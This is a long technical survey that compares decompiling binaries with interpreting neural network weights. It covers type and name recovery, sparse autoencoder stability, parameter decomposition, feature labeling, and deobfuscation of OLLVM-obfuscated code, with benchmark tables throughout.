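The following table shows the share of structures whose layout each system recovered correctly. A layout is the structure's size and the offset, width and type of each member. RealType is a benchmark of C programs, and its results are averaged over four optimization levels. The other set contains functions from Windows system files that handle remote procedure calls.

| System | RealType | Windows |
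|---|---:|---:|
| LOHRE | 57.9% | 35.6% |
| LOHRE without running the code | 19.3% | 9.2% |
| LOHRE without combining functions | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| ReSym | 23.4% | 13.3% |
| Idioms | 13.9% | 2.2% |

Without the runs, LOHRE did worse than ReSym, an older system with fine-tuned models, so its advantage comes mostly from checking guesses and little from the language model's knowledge of typical code. The checks take almost seven minutes per function on average, while Idioms takes about two seconds. Optimization lowered LOHRE's score only slightly, from 60.6% at O0 to 56.1% at O3, but the benchmark was built with inlining off. Large structures remain difficult because programs rarely use some of their fields, and the tests provide no evidence of a field that no tested function uses.

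### Three features in two dimensions

In a network, several variables can occupy the same place at the same time. Suppose a layer has only two dimensions but has to represent three features. It can assign them three directions at 120 degrees to each other:

$$f_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad f_2 = \left(-\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad f_3 = \left(-\tfrac12,\ -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

The activation vector is the sum of the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its strength. A later layer reads a feature by taking the dot product of this vector with the feature's direction. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the three dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, turns them into 1, 0 and 0, the features' actual strengths.

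If the first two features are both active at strength 1, the vector is $(\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ and the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, although the true strengths are 1, 1 and 0. The ReLU correctly sets the third value to 0, but the first two features still appear at half their strength.

This arrangement, called superposition, lets a network represent many more features than it has dimensions. It works well when features are rarely active together. Networks with hundreds of dimensions have room for many nearly perpendicular directions, so each pair interferes much less than in this example.

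Someone who knows the three directions, and knows that at most two of the features are active, can solve for the strengths exactly. But if all three are active at strength 1, the vector is zero, just as it is when none is active, so no method can tell the two cases apart.

Programs sometimes pack several values into one register too, such as two 16-bit numbers in a 32-bit register. Each bit belongs to only one value, and the shifts and masks in the code show where the boundary is, so a decompiler can separate the values exactly. Olah observes that processors make simple layouts convenient by operating on whole bytes. A network's nonlinear functions act on one neuron at a time, which similarly makes it more likely that a feature will get its own neuron. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so an analyst can't assume that each neuron represents a single feature.

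### Sparse autoencoders

The analyst usually knows neither the directions nor how many there are. A sparse autoencoder tries to learn them from a large collection of activation vectors. It is a small network that converts each vector $h$ into a long list of numbers $z$ and then tries to rebuild $h$ from them:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\, h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

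Each entry of $z$ is called a latent, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its direction. Training reduces the difference between $h$ and $\hat h$ while keeping most latents at zero. The older kind of autoencoder uses a ReLU for $\sigma$ and penalizes the sum of the latents (an L1 penalty). A TopK autoencoder keeps the $k$ largest latents and sets the rest to zero. If the network adds up a few features at a time, the learned directions should be those features.

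An autoencoder that has learned the right directions can still compute their strengths incorrectly. To measure $f_1$ correctly whether it is active alone or together with $f_2$ or $f_3$, the encoder would need weights that don't respond to either $f_2$ or $f_3$, but in two dimensions such weights don't respond to $f_1$ either.

### Training the autoencoder twice

If autoencoders recovered the network's own variables, two of them trained on the same activations should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights. They trained two TopK autoencoders with about 32,000 latents each on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, and paired up the latents so that their overall similarity was as high as possible. A latent counted as shared if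 its encoder and decoder weights both led to the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. (The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

Only 42% of the latents were shared between runs, and on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents, only 30% were. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one of them appeared in none of the others. Many of these unmatched latents looked meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in another run responded to characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an autoencoder is a useful way to divide up the activations, but does not give a complete list of the features the model uses.

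Smaller autoencoders shared more latents, and so did those trained with an L1 penalty. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) repeated the test on an autoencoder with 15 latents, trained on activations for whole sentences, and found that an average of 93.3% of the latents matched over five seeds. That supports using a small autoencoder to sort sentences into broad categories, but 15 variables are far too few for a program that describes a language model.

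Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed reply in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2 and checked how often each latent reappeared. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. Paulo and Belrose used other models, mostly larger autoencoders, and a stricter test that also compared the encoder weights, so the two results don't contradict each other.

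Gerasimov and colleagues then removed latents and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. Because unstable latents fired less often, the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, but this still did much less harm. Unstable latents also tended to respond to surface details such as punctuation and fragments of words.

Although the unstable latents differ individually from run to run, together they cover much the same part of the activation space each time, so they are not just noise. Two autoencoders can place a group of features in the same plane but use different axes for it. To check that this could explain the instability, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features in one plane. The other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, while those in the plane had only about a one-in-four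 chance of reappearing. The researchers note that features in real models may be unstable for other reasons too.

More training reduced the share of unstable latents to about 8%, where it leveled off. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty had almost no unstable latents, but they captured only 83% of the variance in the activations, while a comparable TopK autoencoder captured 89%. Pooling the latents from many runs and initializing a new autoencoder with the ones that reappeared most often was a better compromise, because it improved stability with little loss of accuracy.

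Stability is also a useful check on interpretations. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, a language model could write convincing descriptions of many latents, but almost none were stable. A readable description is therefore weak evidence that a feature belongs to the network.

### Splitting the weights

Autoencoders divide up the data but not the network's operations, whereas parameter decomposition divides up the weights. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes how the method developed. The first version split a network into components that each had as many parameters as the whole network, which took a lot of compute. Its successor used much smaller components. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) extended the method to a complete small language model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*.

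They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces plus a remainder:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta .$$

Each piece reads how much of the direction $v_c$ is present in its input and writes that amount in the direction $u_c$. There can be more pieces than dimensions, so the method can separate operations on features in superposition.

Many sets of pieces add up to the same matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues look for one in which the network needs few pieces for any given token. They train a second network to predict how important each piece is, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the prediction is 0, removing all or part of the piece should leave the output unchanged, whichever other unimportant pieces are also removed. Two pieces therefore can't be called unimportant merely because they cancel each other, since removing only one would change the output. There are far too many combinations of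 removals to test, so training uses random ones and also searches for those that change the output most.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied this to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters and obtained about 10,000 pieces in use. On average, 205 of them mattered at each position. Keeping only those raised the model's prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original had reached after about 12% of its training. The decomposition also did not fully pass its own test. A short search for harmful combinations changed the output moderately, and a search eight times as long made it unrecognizable. They think complete resistance to such a search might not be desirable.

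Parameter decomposition gave only partly stable results across seeds. When each direction from one run was matched to its closest counterpart in a run with another seed, the average cosine was about 0.5, compared with 0.13 before training. For whole pieces, which have to match in both directions, it was 0.28. Transcoders, which are related to autoencoders and imitate an MLP, reached 0.81 when trained to reproduce each layer's activations, but only 0.44 when trained, like the weight pieces, to preserve the model's final output. Part of the instability may therefore come from training to preserve only the output, which leaves more freedom inside the network.

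The pieces of weights did better on feature splitting, a related problem in which a larger dictionary breaks one feature into several similar ones. In a small transcoder, 57% of latents had more than one match in a version eight times as large, compared with 2.7% for the pieces. But a match required a cosine above 0.5, which many pieces don't reach even between two runs of the same size, so some of this difference may reflect missing matches rather than less splitting.

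Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that a single correct decomposition exists. Training may leave a network with a range of decompositions that explain it equally well. Binaries have milder cases of this ambiguity, such as the two integers that could be a structure or an array, where either choice gives exactly the same behavior.

### Borrowing coordinates from the input

Huang and colleagues did not have to search for features, because D-RASP starts from variables whose entries have known meanings, one for each symbol or position. Suppose the three directions above are the embeddings of three symbols, and an attention head scores two positions by the dot product of their embeddings. In D-RASP, this becomes a `select` with the matrix

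$$E^\top E = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & -0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each symbol has its own row and column, so the symbols no longer overlap. Their interference now appears in the matrix's −0.5 entries. If the symbols appear equally often, the average of their embeddings is zero, while the D-RASP variable holds 1/3 for each symbol. The program is still equivalent because each row of the matrix sums to zero, which cancels this extra information.

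Olah had allowed for this kind of shortcut, writing that transformers with attention but no MLPs can be described entirely through their inputs and outputs, much as some functions can be described by their arguments and return value.

The shortcut often fails for MLPs. If an MLP matches a function in the library, its output also gets readable coordinates, but most MLPs in the published programs had no match. An analyst can still interpret an unmatched MLP from the symbols it promotes or the positions it causes a head to attend to, unless it feeds only another MLP.

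Variables for combinations of symbols can be impractically large even when the operation is known. A variable for three neighboring symbols, like the one in the copying network, has an entry for every possible triple, which would mean $1.25 \times 10^{14}$ entries with 50,000 tokens. A feature such as "this is a legal citation" summarizes a huge number of combinations in one number, but somebody has to find the feature before it can be used in a program.

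### Is finding variables the central task?

Huang and colleagues could largely avoid searching for understandable variables in the small networks they decompiled, so Olah's claim that finding such variables is arguably the central task does not fit those networks.

In a binary, it is also hard to identify variables before analyzing the operations that use them. The decompiler split `w0` by following the operations on it, and LOHRE identified a pointer from how the program used it. Olah himself says that variables get their meaning from these operations. An analyst can also put off identifying variables in a binary, since Ghidra's line with the raw offset is correct, though hard to read, and the analyst can add the structure later.

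For language models, his claim is more convincing, because nobody knows how to describe their MLPs in terms of tokens alone. But finding features may not be enough. Researchers couldn't work out how five layers look up an athlete's sport, even though they knew the layers' inputs and outputs. Bushnaq and colleagues similarly complain that autoencoders and transcoders have revealed a lot about what networks represent but much less about how the weights compute it.

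An analyst who adopts an autoencoder's variables also loses some accuracy. The TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 left about a tenth of the variance unexplained, so a program written only in their latents would differ from the network even before anyone simplified it. One could keep the program exact by carrying the unexplained part along as an extra vector, as Bushnaq and colleagues do with the remainder $\Delta$ of each matrix, but every later step would then have to read a variable that nobody understands.

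## Giving names to what has been recovered

Even when a decompiler separates the variables correctly, it gives them names like `uVar1` and `param_1`. The D-RASP programs also use names like `s1` and `a1`. *STRIDE* (2024), a paper on recovering types, points out that names don't directly affect how a program executes. Analysis of a stripped binary therefore can't determine the original names, and anyone who wants better ones has to guess.

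### Predicting names from use

Guessed names can be good because programmers tend to choose similar names in similar code. In Ghidra's version of `digit_sum`, for example, `uVar1` starts at zero, grows on every pass through the loop, and becomes the return value. Programmers often call such a variable `total` or `sum`.

Early tools chose names using handwritten rules. Abusabha and Hwang describe two, DREAM and DREAM++, that gave descriptive names to loop variables and named the arguments of `strcpy` after their roles as source and destination. Such rules are easy to understand but work poorly outside the patterns their developers anticipated.

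In *DIRE*, Lacomis, Yin and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network instead. They compiled C projects from GitHub with debugging information and decompiled the binaries to get pseudocode with the original names. Then they removed the debugging information and decompiled again to get pseudocode with placeholder names. The two versions often differ in more than names, so the researchers matched variables by the addresses of the instructions that access them. They collected about 3.2 million functions this way without labeling anything by hand.

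DIRE processes the pseudocode both as text and as a syntax tree with extra links connecting all mentions of a variable. It recovered up to 74.3% of the original names exactly, while the researchers' previous system, which used only the text, recovered 12.7% on its own test data. DIRE can also use the function's name as a clue if the binary hasn't been fully stripped. The two arguments of `mystrcopy`, for example, are probably the source and destination of a copy.

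VarBERT, which *STRIDE* described as the state of the art in 2024, is a transformer that learns by filling in hidden names. It can only choose from a list of names that appeared in its training data. The revised version of *Symbol Preference Aware Generative Models for Recovering Variable Names from Stripped Binary* (2023) reported that more than half of the variable names in the training data occurred only once, so new programs are likely to contain many names that are not on the list. On names absent from training, VarBERT's precision was 8.5%, which is presumably above zero because the scoring gave credit for parts of names. The paper's own system, GenNm, generates names instead of choosing them from a list, and reached 22.8%.

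### Scoring a predicted name

The simplest score for recovered names is the share that match the originals exactly. *Statistical Analysis of Executability and Program Equivalence in Decompilation* (2026) gives the example of a function with variables `count`, `buffer` and `total`. A decompiler that names them `count`, `buf` and `total` scores 2/3, although `buf` and `buffer` mean the same thing to a programmer. The paper excludes very common names such as `i` and `len` from the score.

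Programmers would do badly on this test themselves. *REBENCH* (Won, Ma and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Feitelson and colleagues that two developers have only a 6.9% chance of independently choosing the same name for the same function. DIRE's 74.3% is for variables, which may be easier to agree on, but such a high figure suggests that its test code also shared a lot with its training code.

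Scores also vary between studies. Won and colleagues report that AsmDepictor, a system for naming functions, reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.715 on its developers' data but 0.05 in another group's comparison. Some researchers had made the task easier by giving their models pseudocode from binaries with debug symbols, which let the decompiler show the original data structures. Won and colleagues use stripped binaries in their benchmark and match each variable to its correct name by its position on the stack.

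Newer scores give credit for synonyms. Some compare the meanings of names numerically, and others use a language model's ratings. These scores are fairer to names like `buf`, but they depend on another model's judgment.

### Names are harder to recover than operators

Mächtle, Sriram and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Decompilation*, measured which parts of the source a learned decompiler finds difficult. They tested two versions of LLM4Decompile, one that reads Ghidra's pseudocode and one that reads assembly, each on two benchmarks. At every position in the original source, they gave the model the correct preceding text and checked whether the right token was its first choice. The averages over the four combinations, with 100 functions in each, were:

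| Kind of token | Right token ranked first |
|---|---:|
| Brackets, semicolons and commas | 88.5% |
| Literals, such as numbers and strings | 87.8% |
| Operators | 87.4% |
| Identifiers | 76.3% |
| Keywords | 73.8% |

Mächtle and colleagues explain that control flow and expression structure largely determine the operators and punctuation, while compilation discards the names. Compilation also discards keywords such as `const` and `static`, which helps to explain why the model did even worse on keywords. The figure for identifiers probably overstates how well the model can produce a new name, because it includes repeated uses, where the model only has to reproduce a name from earlier in the text.

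Names matter much less for recovering behavior. Kohli and colleagues ran the decompilers from their comparison of optimization levels on binaries with and without symbols. The table gives re-executability and a readability score, which is the output's score on an index of 31 features minus the score of Ghidra's pseudocode:

| System | Re-executability, with symbols | Re-executability, stripped | Readability, with symbols | Readability, stripped |
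|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Agent4Decompile | 59% | 58% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| FidelityGPT | 35% | 35% | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| SK2Decompile | 33% | 34% | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| DeGPT | 24% | 26% | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| LLM4Decompile, reading pseudocode | 29% | 23% | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| LLM4Decompile, reading assembly | 6% | 4% | −0.38 | −0.57 |

Kohli and colleagues conclude that stripping mainly harms readability. The harm is small for the first four systems and large for LLM4Decompile, which also recovered fewer working functions from stripped binaries. But the index mostly measures code structure, so it may miss much of the damage to names.

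### Structure first, names second

*SK2Decompile* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides the work between two language models. The first translates pseudocode into C with sensible loops and data structures but placeholder names. The second replaces the placeholders. In one example, the first model should turn the expression `*(uint8_t *)(v5 + 1)` into `var3->field2->field3`, and the second should rename `var3` to `entry` and `field2` to `key`.

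Let $u$ be the pseudocode, $i$ the program with placeholders and $s$ the source with names. The probability of a particular source is then

$$P(s \mid u) = \sum_i P(s \mid i, u)\, P(i \mid u) \;\approx\; \sum_i P(s \mid i)\, P(i \mid u).$$

The approximation assumes that once the structure is clear, the messy pseudocode adds almost no information about the names. The second model can then work from $i$ alone, which is much easier to read than the pseudocode. The assumption fails if the first model makes a mistake, because the second model no longer has the pseudocode to check against.

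Separating the steps also lets Tan and colleagues train each model toward a different goal. Ordinary training compares the output with the source token by token, and may penalize a reasonable synonym as heavily as a misplaced semicolon that prevents compilation. So they add reinforcement learning. The structure model gets a reward only if its program compiles, and a larger one if it also uses the right set of placeholders. The naming model's reward depends on how close its code is in meaning to the original source, measured by the cosine similarity between their embeddings.

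Before this extra stage, the two-step method recovered working versions of 63.8% of functions on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, while a single model given a similar amount of training recovered 54.9%. The structure model alone reached 62.6%, so the naming step added little. On MBPP, another set of exercises, the naming step raised the rate from 47.3% to 52.8%. Consistent renaming shouldn't normally change whether a program works, so the naming model was probably also changing the code. Those changes helped on average, but an analyst can't assume that this naming step preserves the program's behavior.

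Tan and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini to rate the names from 1 to 5. SK2Decompile averaged 4.24 and 4.12 on the two sets of exercises, but only 2.42 and 3.06 on two sets of functions from real projects. GPT-5-mini's own decompilations scored 4.23, 4.08, 2.37 and 2.87, in the same order. The differences between the systems are mostly small, and GPT-5-mini was rating its own output. Both systems did much worse on real projects, perhaps because the names there depend more on knowing what the rest of the program is for.

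### Labels for the features of a network

The latents of a sparse autoencoder also start without names. To label one automatically, researchers run the network on a large collection of text, pick out the passages on which the latent is most active, and have a language model describe what those passages have in common. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) warns that such a description is only a hypothesis, and that researchers have often treated hypotheses as conclusions.

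One way to test a label is to give it to a person or a language model along with new passages, and ask how active the feature will be on each. The score may be the correlation between predicted and actual activations, or the share of passages correctly sorted into active and inactive.

A poor label can still score well. The previous section mentioned a latent that responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Suppose a language model labels it "legal text", 1% of all passages are legal, and 5% of those activate the latent. On a test with 50 passages that activate it and 50 random ones that don't, this label would be right about 99.5% of the time, because the random passages would almost never be legal. But the label is too broad, since 95% of legal passages don't activate the latent. The test would have to include more of those passages to show this.

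Even a label that perfectly predicts when a feature activates doesn't describe what the network does with that feature. To find out, researchers remove or strengthen the feature and check whether the output changes as the label implies. The label may then need to change. For example, a feature that responds to opening brackets may serve to make a closing bracket more likely. Sharkey and colleagues prefer descriptions that cover both what activates a component and what effects it has.

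A convincing label doesn't show that the feature is a natural unit of the network. Sharkey and colleagues point out that researchers can find plausible descriptions for arbitrarily chosen directions in activation space, and Gerasimov and colleagues got convincing descriptions even for a GPT-2 with random weights.

D-RASP programs need fewer such labels. A primitive such as `k==q-1` is the operation the program runs, so a wrong primitive changes the program's output, and match accuracy can reveal the mistake. A label such as "legal text" has no effect on the program, like a variable name in C, so a wrong label can't be detected from the output.

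### Names that existed and names that never did

The names missing from a stripped binary once existed in its source code. Researchers can therefore take open-source programs, remove the names, train a model to restore them, and score it against the originals. When an analyst later uses the model on malware, the original names are unavailable, but the model has at least learned from real examples.

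Nobody can make examples that pair a trained network's features with their original names, because the features never had names. A language model that labels them has to rely on its general knowledge, and researchers have to score its labels against the network's behavior. Networks compiled with Tracr are an exception, since the RASP program gives the meaning of each variable, but a method that labels these tidy networks correctly may still fail on trained ones.

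Scoring against behavior also has an advantage, because anyone with the weights can test a feature label's predictions on as many inputs as they like. An original variable name is only one programmer's choice, and matching it doesn't prove that the name is informative. An analyst can also test some names in a binary, for instance by running the program to see whether `len` holds a length, but the name scores described above don't require this.

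Wrong names can mislead people whether a program was recovered from a binary or from neural network weights. VarBERT gave the name `duk_len` to a variable originally called `n`. The prefix `duk` came from an unrelated program in the training data. Renaming a variable doesn't change what the function does, so tests wouldn't catch the mistake. But an analyst who recognized the prefix could conclude that the binary contains code from that program and waste time looking for its known bugs.

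For neural networks, Sharkey and colleagues describe a study by Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) of BERT, an early language model. People looked at the text that most strongly activated particular directions in the model and described what it had in common. Their descriptions of the same direction differed dramatically depending on which dataset the text came from. A reader who had seen only one description could therefore have been confident about the direction's meaning but wrong about which other text would activate it.

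## Obfuscated programs and weights that are merely hard to read

Removing the names from a binary makes it harder to read. Some developers also run the program through an obfuscator, which *A Taxonomy of Obfuscating Transformations* (Collberg, Thomborson and Low, 1997) describes as a tool that turns a program into an equivalent one that people find harder to understand. Companies use obfuscation to protect trade secrets and copy protection, and malware authors use it to evade virus scanners and slow down analysts. An optimizing compiler also makes code harder to read, but only as a side effect, while an obfuscator is designed to do so and usually makes the program slower and larger.

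Udupa, Debray and Madou's *Deobfuscation* distinguishes surface obfuscation, such as scrambling variable names, from deep obfuscation, which changes the program's structure. A stripped binary has no variable names to scramble, so only deep obfuscation matters here.

### Flattening, fake branches and substitutions

Obfuscator-LLVM, or OLLVM, is an open-source obfuscator that works inside a compiler. It offers three techniques, which are easiest to see in C.

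Control-flow flattening cuts a function into blocks and puts them all in one `switch` statement inside a loop. A new variable determines which block runs next. Flattening turns `digit_sum` into something like this:

```c
unsigned digit_sum(unsigned n) {
    unsigned total = 0, state = 7;
    for (;;) switch (state) {
        case 3: total += n % 10;
                n = n / 10;
                state = 7;
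                break;
        case 7: state = n > 0 ? 3 : 9;
                break;
        case 9: return total;
    }
}
```

The arithmetic is still readable, but the control flow graph no longer shows the order of the steps, because nearly every block comes from the `switch` and goes back to it.

Bogus control flow adds branches that never run. The obfuscator guards them with an opaque predicate, a condition whose outcome it knows in advance but an analyst has to work out:

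```c
if (y < 10 || x * (x - 1) % 2 == 0)
    total += n % 10;
else
    total ^= n << 3;     /* never runs */
```

Here `x` and `y` are unsigned global variables. One of any two consecutive numbers is even, so `x * (x - 1)` is always even and the condition is always true.

Instruction substitution replaces a simple operation with a longer equivalent. For example, `total + n % 10` can become `total - (0 - n % 10)`, and the exclusive or `a ^ b` can become `(~a & b) | (a & ~b)`.

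In *Deobfuscation recovering an OLLVM protected program*, the security company Quarkslab undid all three obfuscation techniques on a small function with four branches. For flattening, the analysts used symbolic execution, which runs code with symbols in place of unknown inputs, to find which blocks could follow each block. They could then link the blocks directly and discard the `switch`. They removed the other two techniques with rules for particular patterns, such as replacing `x * (x - 1) % 2` with zero. Their script still recovered the function when they applied all three techniques together.

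The rules have to match exactly. A comment in OLLVM's source gives the opaque predicate as `x * (x + 1)`, and the analysts' rule failed until they noticed that the code subtracts one instead. They acknowledge that having the obfuscator's source helped, since finding every substitution by hand can take a long time.

Some obfuscated expressions mix arithmetic with bitwise operations and don't fit a short list of patterns. For example, `(a ^ b) + 2 * (a & b)` equals `a + b`. *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026) describes GooMBA, a tool that simplifies such expressions and uses a solver to verify that the old and new versions are equivalent.

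Obfuscators can make flattening harder to undo. Udupa and colleagues describe a version in which the values for `state` come from a global array that the function's callers fill in, so the function no longer contains them. Another version adds decoy blocks that write misleading values through pointers. Analysts can respond by giving each block its own copy of the `switch`. In the example above, an analysis that merges everything at the single `switch` can establish only that `state` is 3, 7 or 9. With separate copies, it can establish that block 7 always follows block 3.

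Analysts can also run the program and record which blocks follow which. This misses some connections because no set of test runs covers every input, whereas static analysis tends to include connections the program never follows. Udupa and colleagues combine the two methods but warn that the resulting graph may still contain extra connections or lack real ones.

### Learned decompilers on obfuscated code

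Many tests of learned decompilers leave out obfuscation. Kohli and colleagues, for example, used only binaries from ordinary compilation. LLM4Decompile tested obfuscated binaries and found that control-flow flattening and bogus control flow cut re-executability by more than 70%. It concluded that its models were unsuitable for such code.

Mächtle and colleagues challenged that conclusion. They took C functions from ExeBench, a collection of real GitHub functions with test inputs and outputs, and compiled them with OLLVM. This gave them 362,647 pairs of source code and obfuscated binary, which they split into training and test sets so that no project appeared in both. They then fine-tuned a version of LLM4Decompile that reads Ghidra's pseudocode for one pass through the training data.

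For each of 1,000 test functions, the model generated 100 candidate programs, and a selection method (the next section covers these) picked one. One method picks the candidate to which the model itself assigns the highest probability per token, and the other runs the candidates and picks the one that gets the most test results right. The table gives the share of functions for which the chosen program passed all its tests:

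| Model | Chosen by probability | Chosen by running the tests |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original LLM4Decompile | 58.1% | 79.5% |
| Fine-tuned on obfuscated code | 77.1% | 88.8% |

The original model did much better than its developers' warning suggested, even without training on obfuscated code. But the right-hand column is optimistic, because the same tests are used to select the program and to check whether it is correct. The 88.8% therefore mostly measures how often at least one of 100 attempts passes. An analyst with an unknown binary has no such tests, but may be able to run the binary and record its outputs. The 77.1% is closer to what an analyst could expect without running it.

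Broken down by technique, the results with selection by tests were:

| Technique | Functions | Original | Fine-tuned |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bogus control flow | 233 | 77.3% | 90.6% |
| Flattening | 208 | 78.8% | 86.1% |
| Flattening after splitting blocks | 251 | 77.7% | 90.8% |
| Instruction substitution | 308 | 83.1% | 87.7% |

Fine-tuning helped least with instruction substitution, which doesn't change the control flow and was the easiest for the original model. Splitting blocks before flattening should make a function harder to recover, so its higher score after fine-tuning is probably due to chance, as a five-point gap is not unusual with 200 to 250 functions per group.

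The experiment lacks a model fine-tuned on unobfuscated versions of the same functions, so some of the improvement could come from additional training on ExeBench rather than from learning to undo obfuscation. The tests are also a weak check for bogus control flow, where a model has to distinguish fake branches from real ones that rarely run. If the model deletes a real branch, a handful of tests may not catch it.

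The training and test samples also came from the same obfuscator with the same four settings. The results show that a model can learn to undo OLLVM in projects it hasn't seen, but they don't show how it would handle a different obfuscator or one that a malware author had modified.

Mächtle and colleagues also tested their method on a function from the Mirai botnet malware that decrypts its hidden strings. However, they compiled Mirai's leaked source themselves with ordinary GCC, so the control flow was not obfuscated. On CodeBLEU, which measured similarity to the source, Ghidra's pseudocode scored 11.3, the original model's output 20.1 and the fine-tuned model's output 27.0.

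The fine-tuned model's version is still wrong. Each entry in Mirai's string table starts with a pointer to the string, and the length follows at offset 8. The model's code reads the length from the start of the entry and treats the bytes after it as the string, so it would decrypt the wrong memory. Ghidra's version has the right offsets despite its lower score. An analyst who only wanted the decryption method could use the model's output, since it correctly combines the data with the four parts of the key.

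### Known and unknown obfuscators

Other studies give less encouraging results for LLM4Decompile. In *Decoupling is a Necessity*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) decompiled functions from real programs and tested whether the output could be used to find the original among 10,853 source functions. With LLM4Decompile's output, the search ranked the right function first for 62% of optimized functions and 43% of obfuscated ones. For flattened functions, the share was only 27%. These figures measure something different from passing tests, and the model didn't get 100 attempts per function.

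The researchers' own system, ReSource, first predicts the outline of the function's loops and conditionals, then has a language model write code to fit it, using hints from similar code. ReSource ranked the right function first for 62% of flattened functions. Without the outline, a language model can make serious mistakes, as in one example where it invented a step that removed leading spaces and skipped characters it should have replaced. Zhou and colleagues expect their outline predictor to work on unfamiliar obfuscation, but they tested it on the same four techniques they used to train it.

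*Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* tested combinations of up to six obfuscation techniques. ChatDEOB, a model fine-tuned for deobfuscation, was best on single techniques, with an average semantic score of 78.24%, but fell to 58.30% when all six were combined. DeepSeek-R1, a general model that reasons before answering, scored higher on all six combined, at 62.89%. *Analyzing Chain of Thought (CoT) Approaches in Control Flow Code Deobfuscation Tasks* (2026) also found that prompting language models to reason step by step improved their results on control flow flattening and opaque predicates.

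The semantic score, which compares the meaning and certain features of two pieces of pseudocode without running either, is a weak measure of success. Code with instruction substitution scored 86.15% before any repair and 82.63% after ChatDEOB's repairs. The field has no standard alternative. *Evaluation Methodologies in Software Protection Research* (2023) reports that researchers agree on what matters, including how confusing an obfuscation is and how well it resists attack, but have no generally accepted way to measure either.

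In *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?*, the rule-based tool D810 outperformed language models on familiar code. It raised the textual similarity between flattened code and its unobfuscated version from 27% to 83%, while the best language model reached 49%. On malware with unfamiliar, hand-made variations, D810's rules often failed and the language models did better.

### What theory says

An ideal obfuscator would produce code that reveals only what anyone could learn by running it on inputs of their choice. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak et al., 2001) proves that no obfuscator can do this for every program.

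The proof starts with two programs. The first contains two secret numbers, $a$ and $b$, and returns $b$ if its input is $a$ and 0 otherwise. The second takes another program as its input, runs that program on $a$, and returns 1 if the result is $b$. Anyone with the code of both can give the first program to the second and get 1, however well they are obfuscated. Someone who can only send inputs and read outputs has almost no chance of guessing $a$, so the first program looks as if it always returns 0. The code therefore reveals a fact that the outputs don't. Barak and colleagues combined the two programs into one to complete the proof.

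The theorem shows that some specially built programs must leak something, but the leak may be a single fact instead of understandable source code. Other programs can hide their secrets well. For example, a login program can store a long random password in a scrambled form from which nobody can feasibly recover it. *Intellectual property protection using obfuscation* argues that such theoretical difficulties do not reduce practical interest in obfuscation.

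Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker goal, called indistinguishability obfuscation. Let $P_0$ and $P_1$ be two programs of the same size that give the same output on every input. An obfuscator $O$, which makes random choices as it works, meets this goal if every efficient test $A$ satisfies

$$\big|\Pr[A(O(P_0)) = 1] - \Pr[A(O(P_1)) = 1]\big| \le \varepsilon ,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is negligibly small. In other words, nobody can feasibly tell which of the two programs the obfuscator started from. If one version of `digit_sum` uses `n % 10` and another uses `n - 10 * (n / 10)`, and both are padded to the same size, their obfuscated forms are indistinguishable.

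The definition lets obfuscated code reveal anything that every equivalent program of that size would reveal, but it still limits decompilers. If a decompiler could recover the short, readable `digit_sum` from the obfuscated form of a padded copy, it would also have to recover it from the obfuscated form of any equivalent program of the same size as the padded copy, however convoluted. Otherwise, its success or failure would distinguish the two obfuscated programs. Such a decompiler would be a very general method for simplifying programs.

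Jain, Lin and Sahai (2021) showed how to build such an obfuscator from well-studied cryptographic assumptions, but the known constructions are far too slow for ordinary software. OLLVM offers no comparable guarantee, and analysts can undo its work because it repeats the same kinds of changes.

### Weights that nobody tried to hide

Ordinary training does not try to hide anything. The weights end up hard to read because nothing in the training goal favors readable ones.

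An obfuscator's developers can also respond to new analysis tools, for instance by moving the values of `state` out of a flattened function. Ordinary training does not adapt to interpretability methods, so researchers can improve a method without causing networks to change in ways that defeat it, as long as nobody uses its results as a training target.

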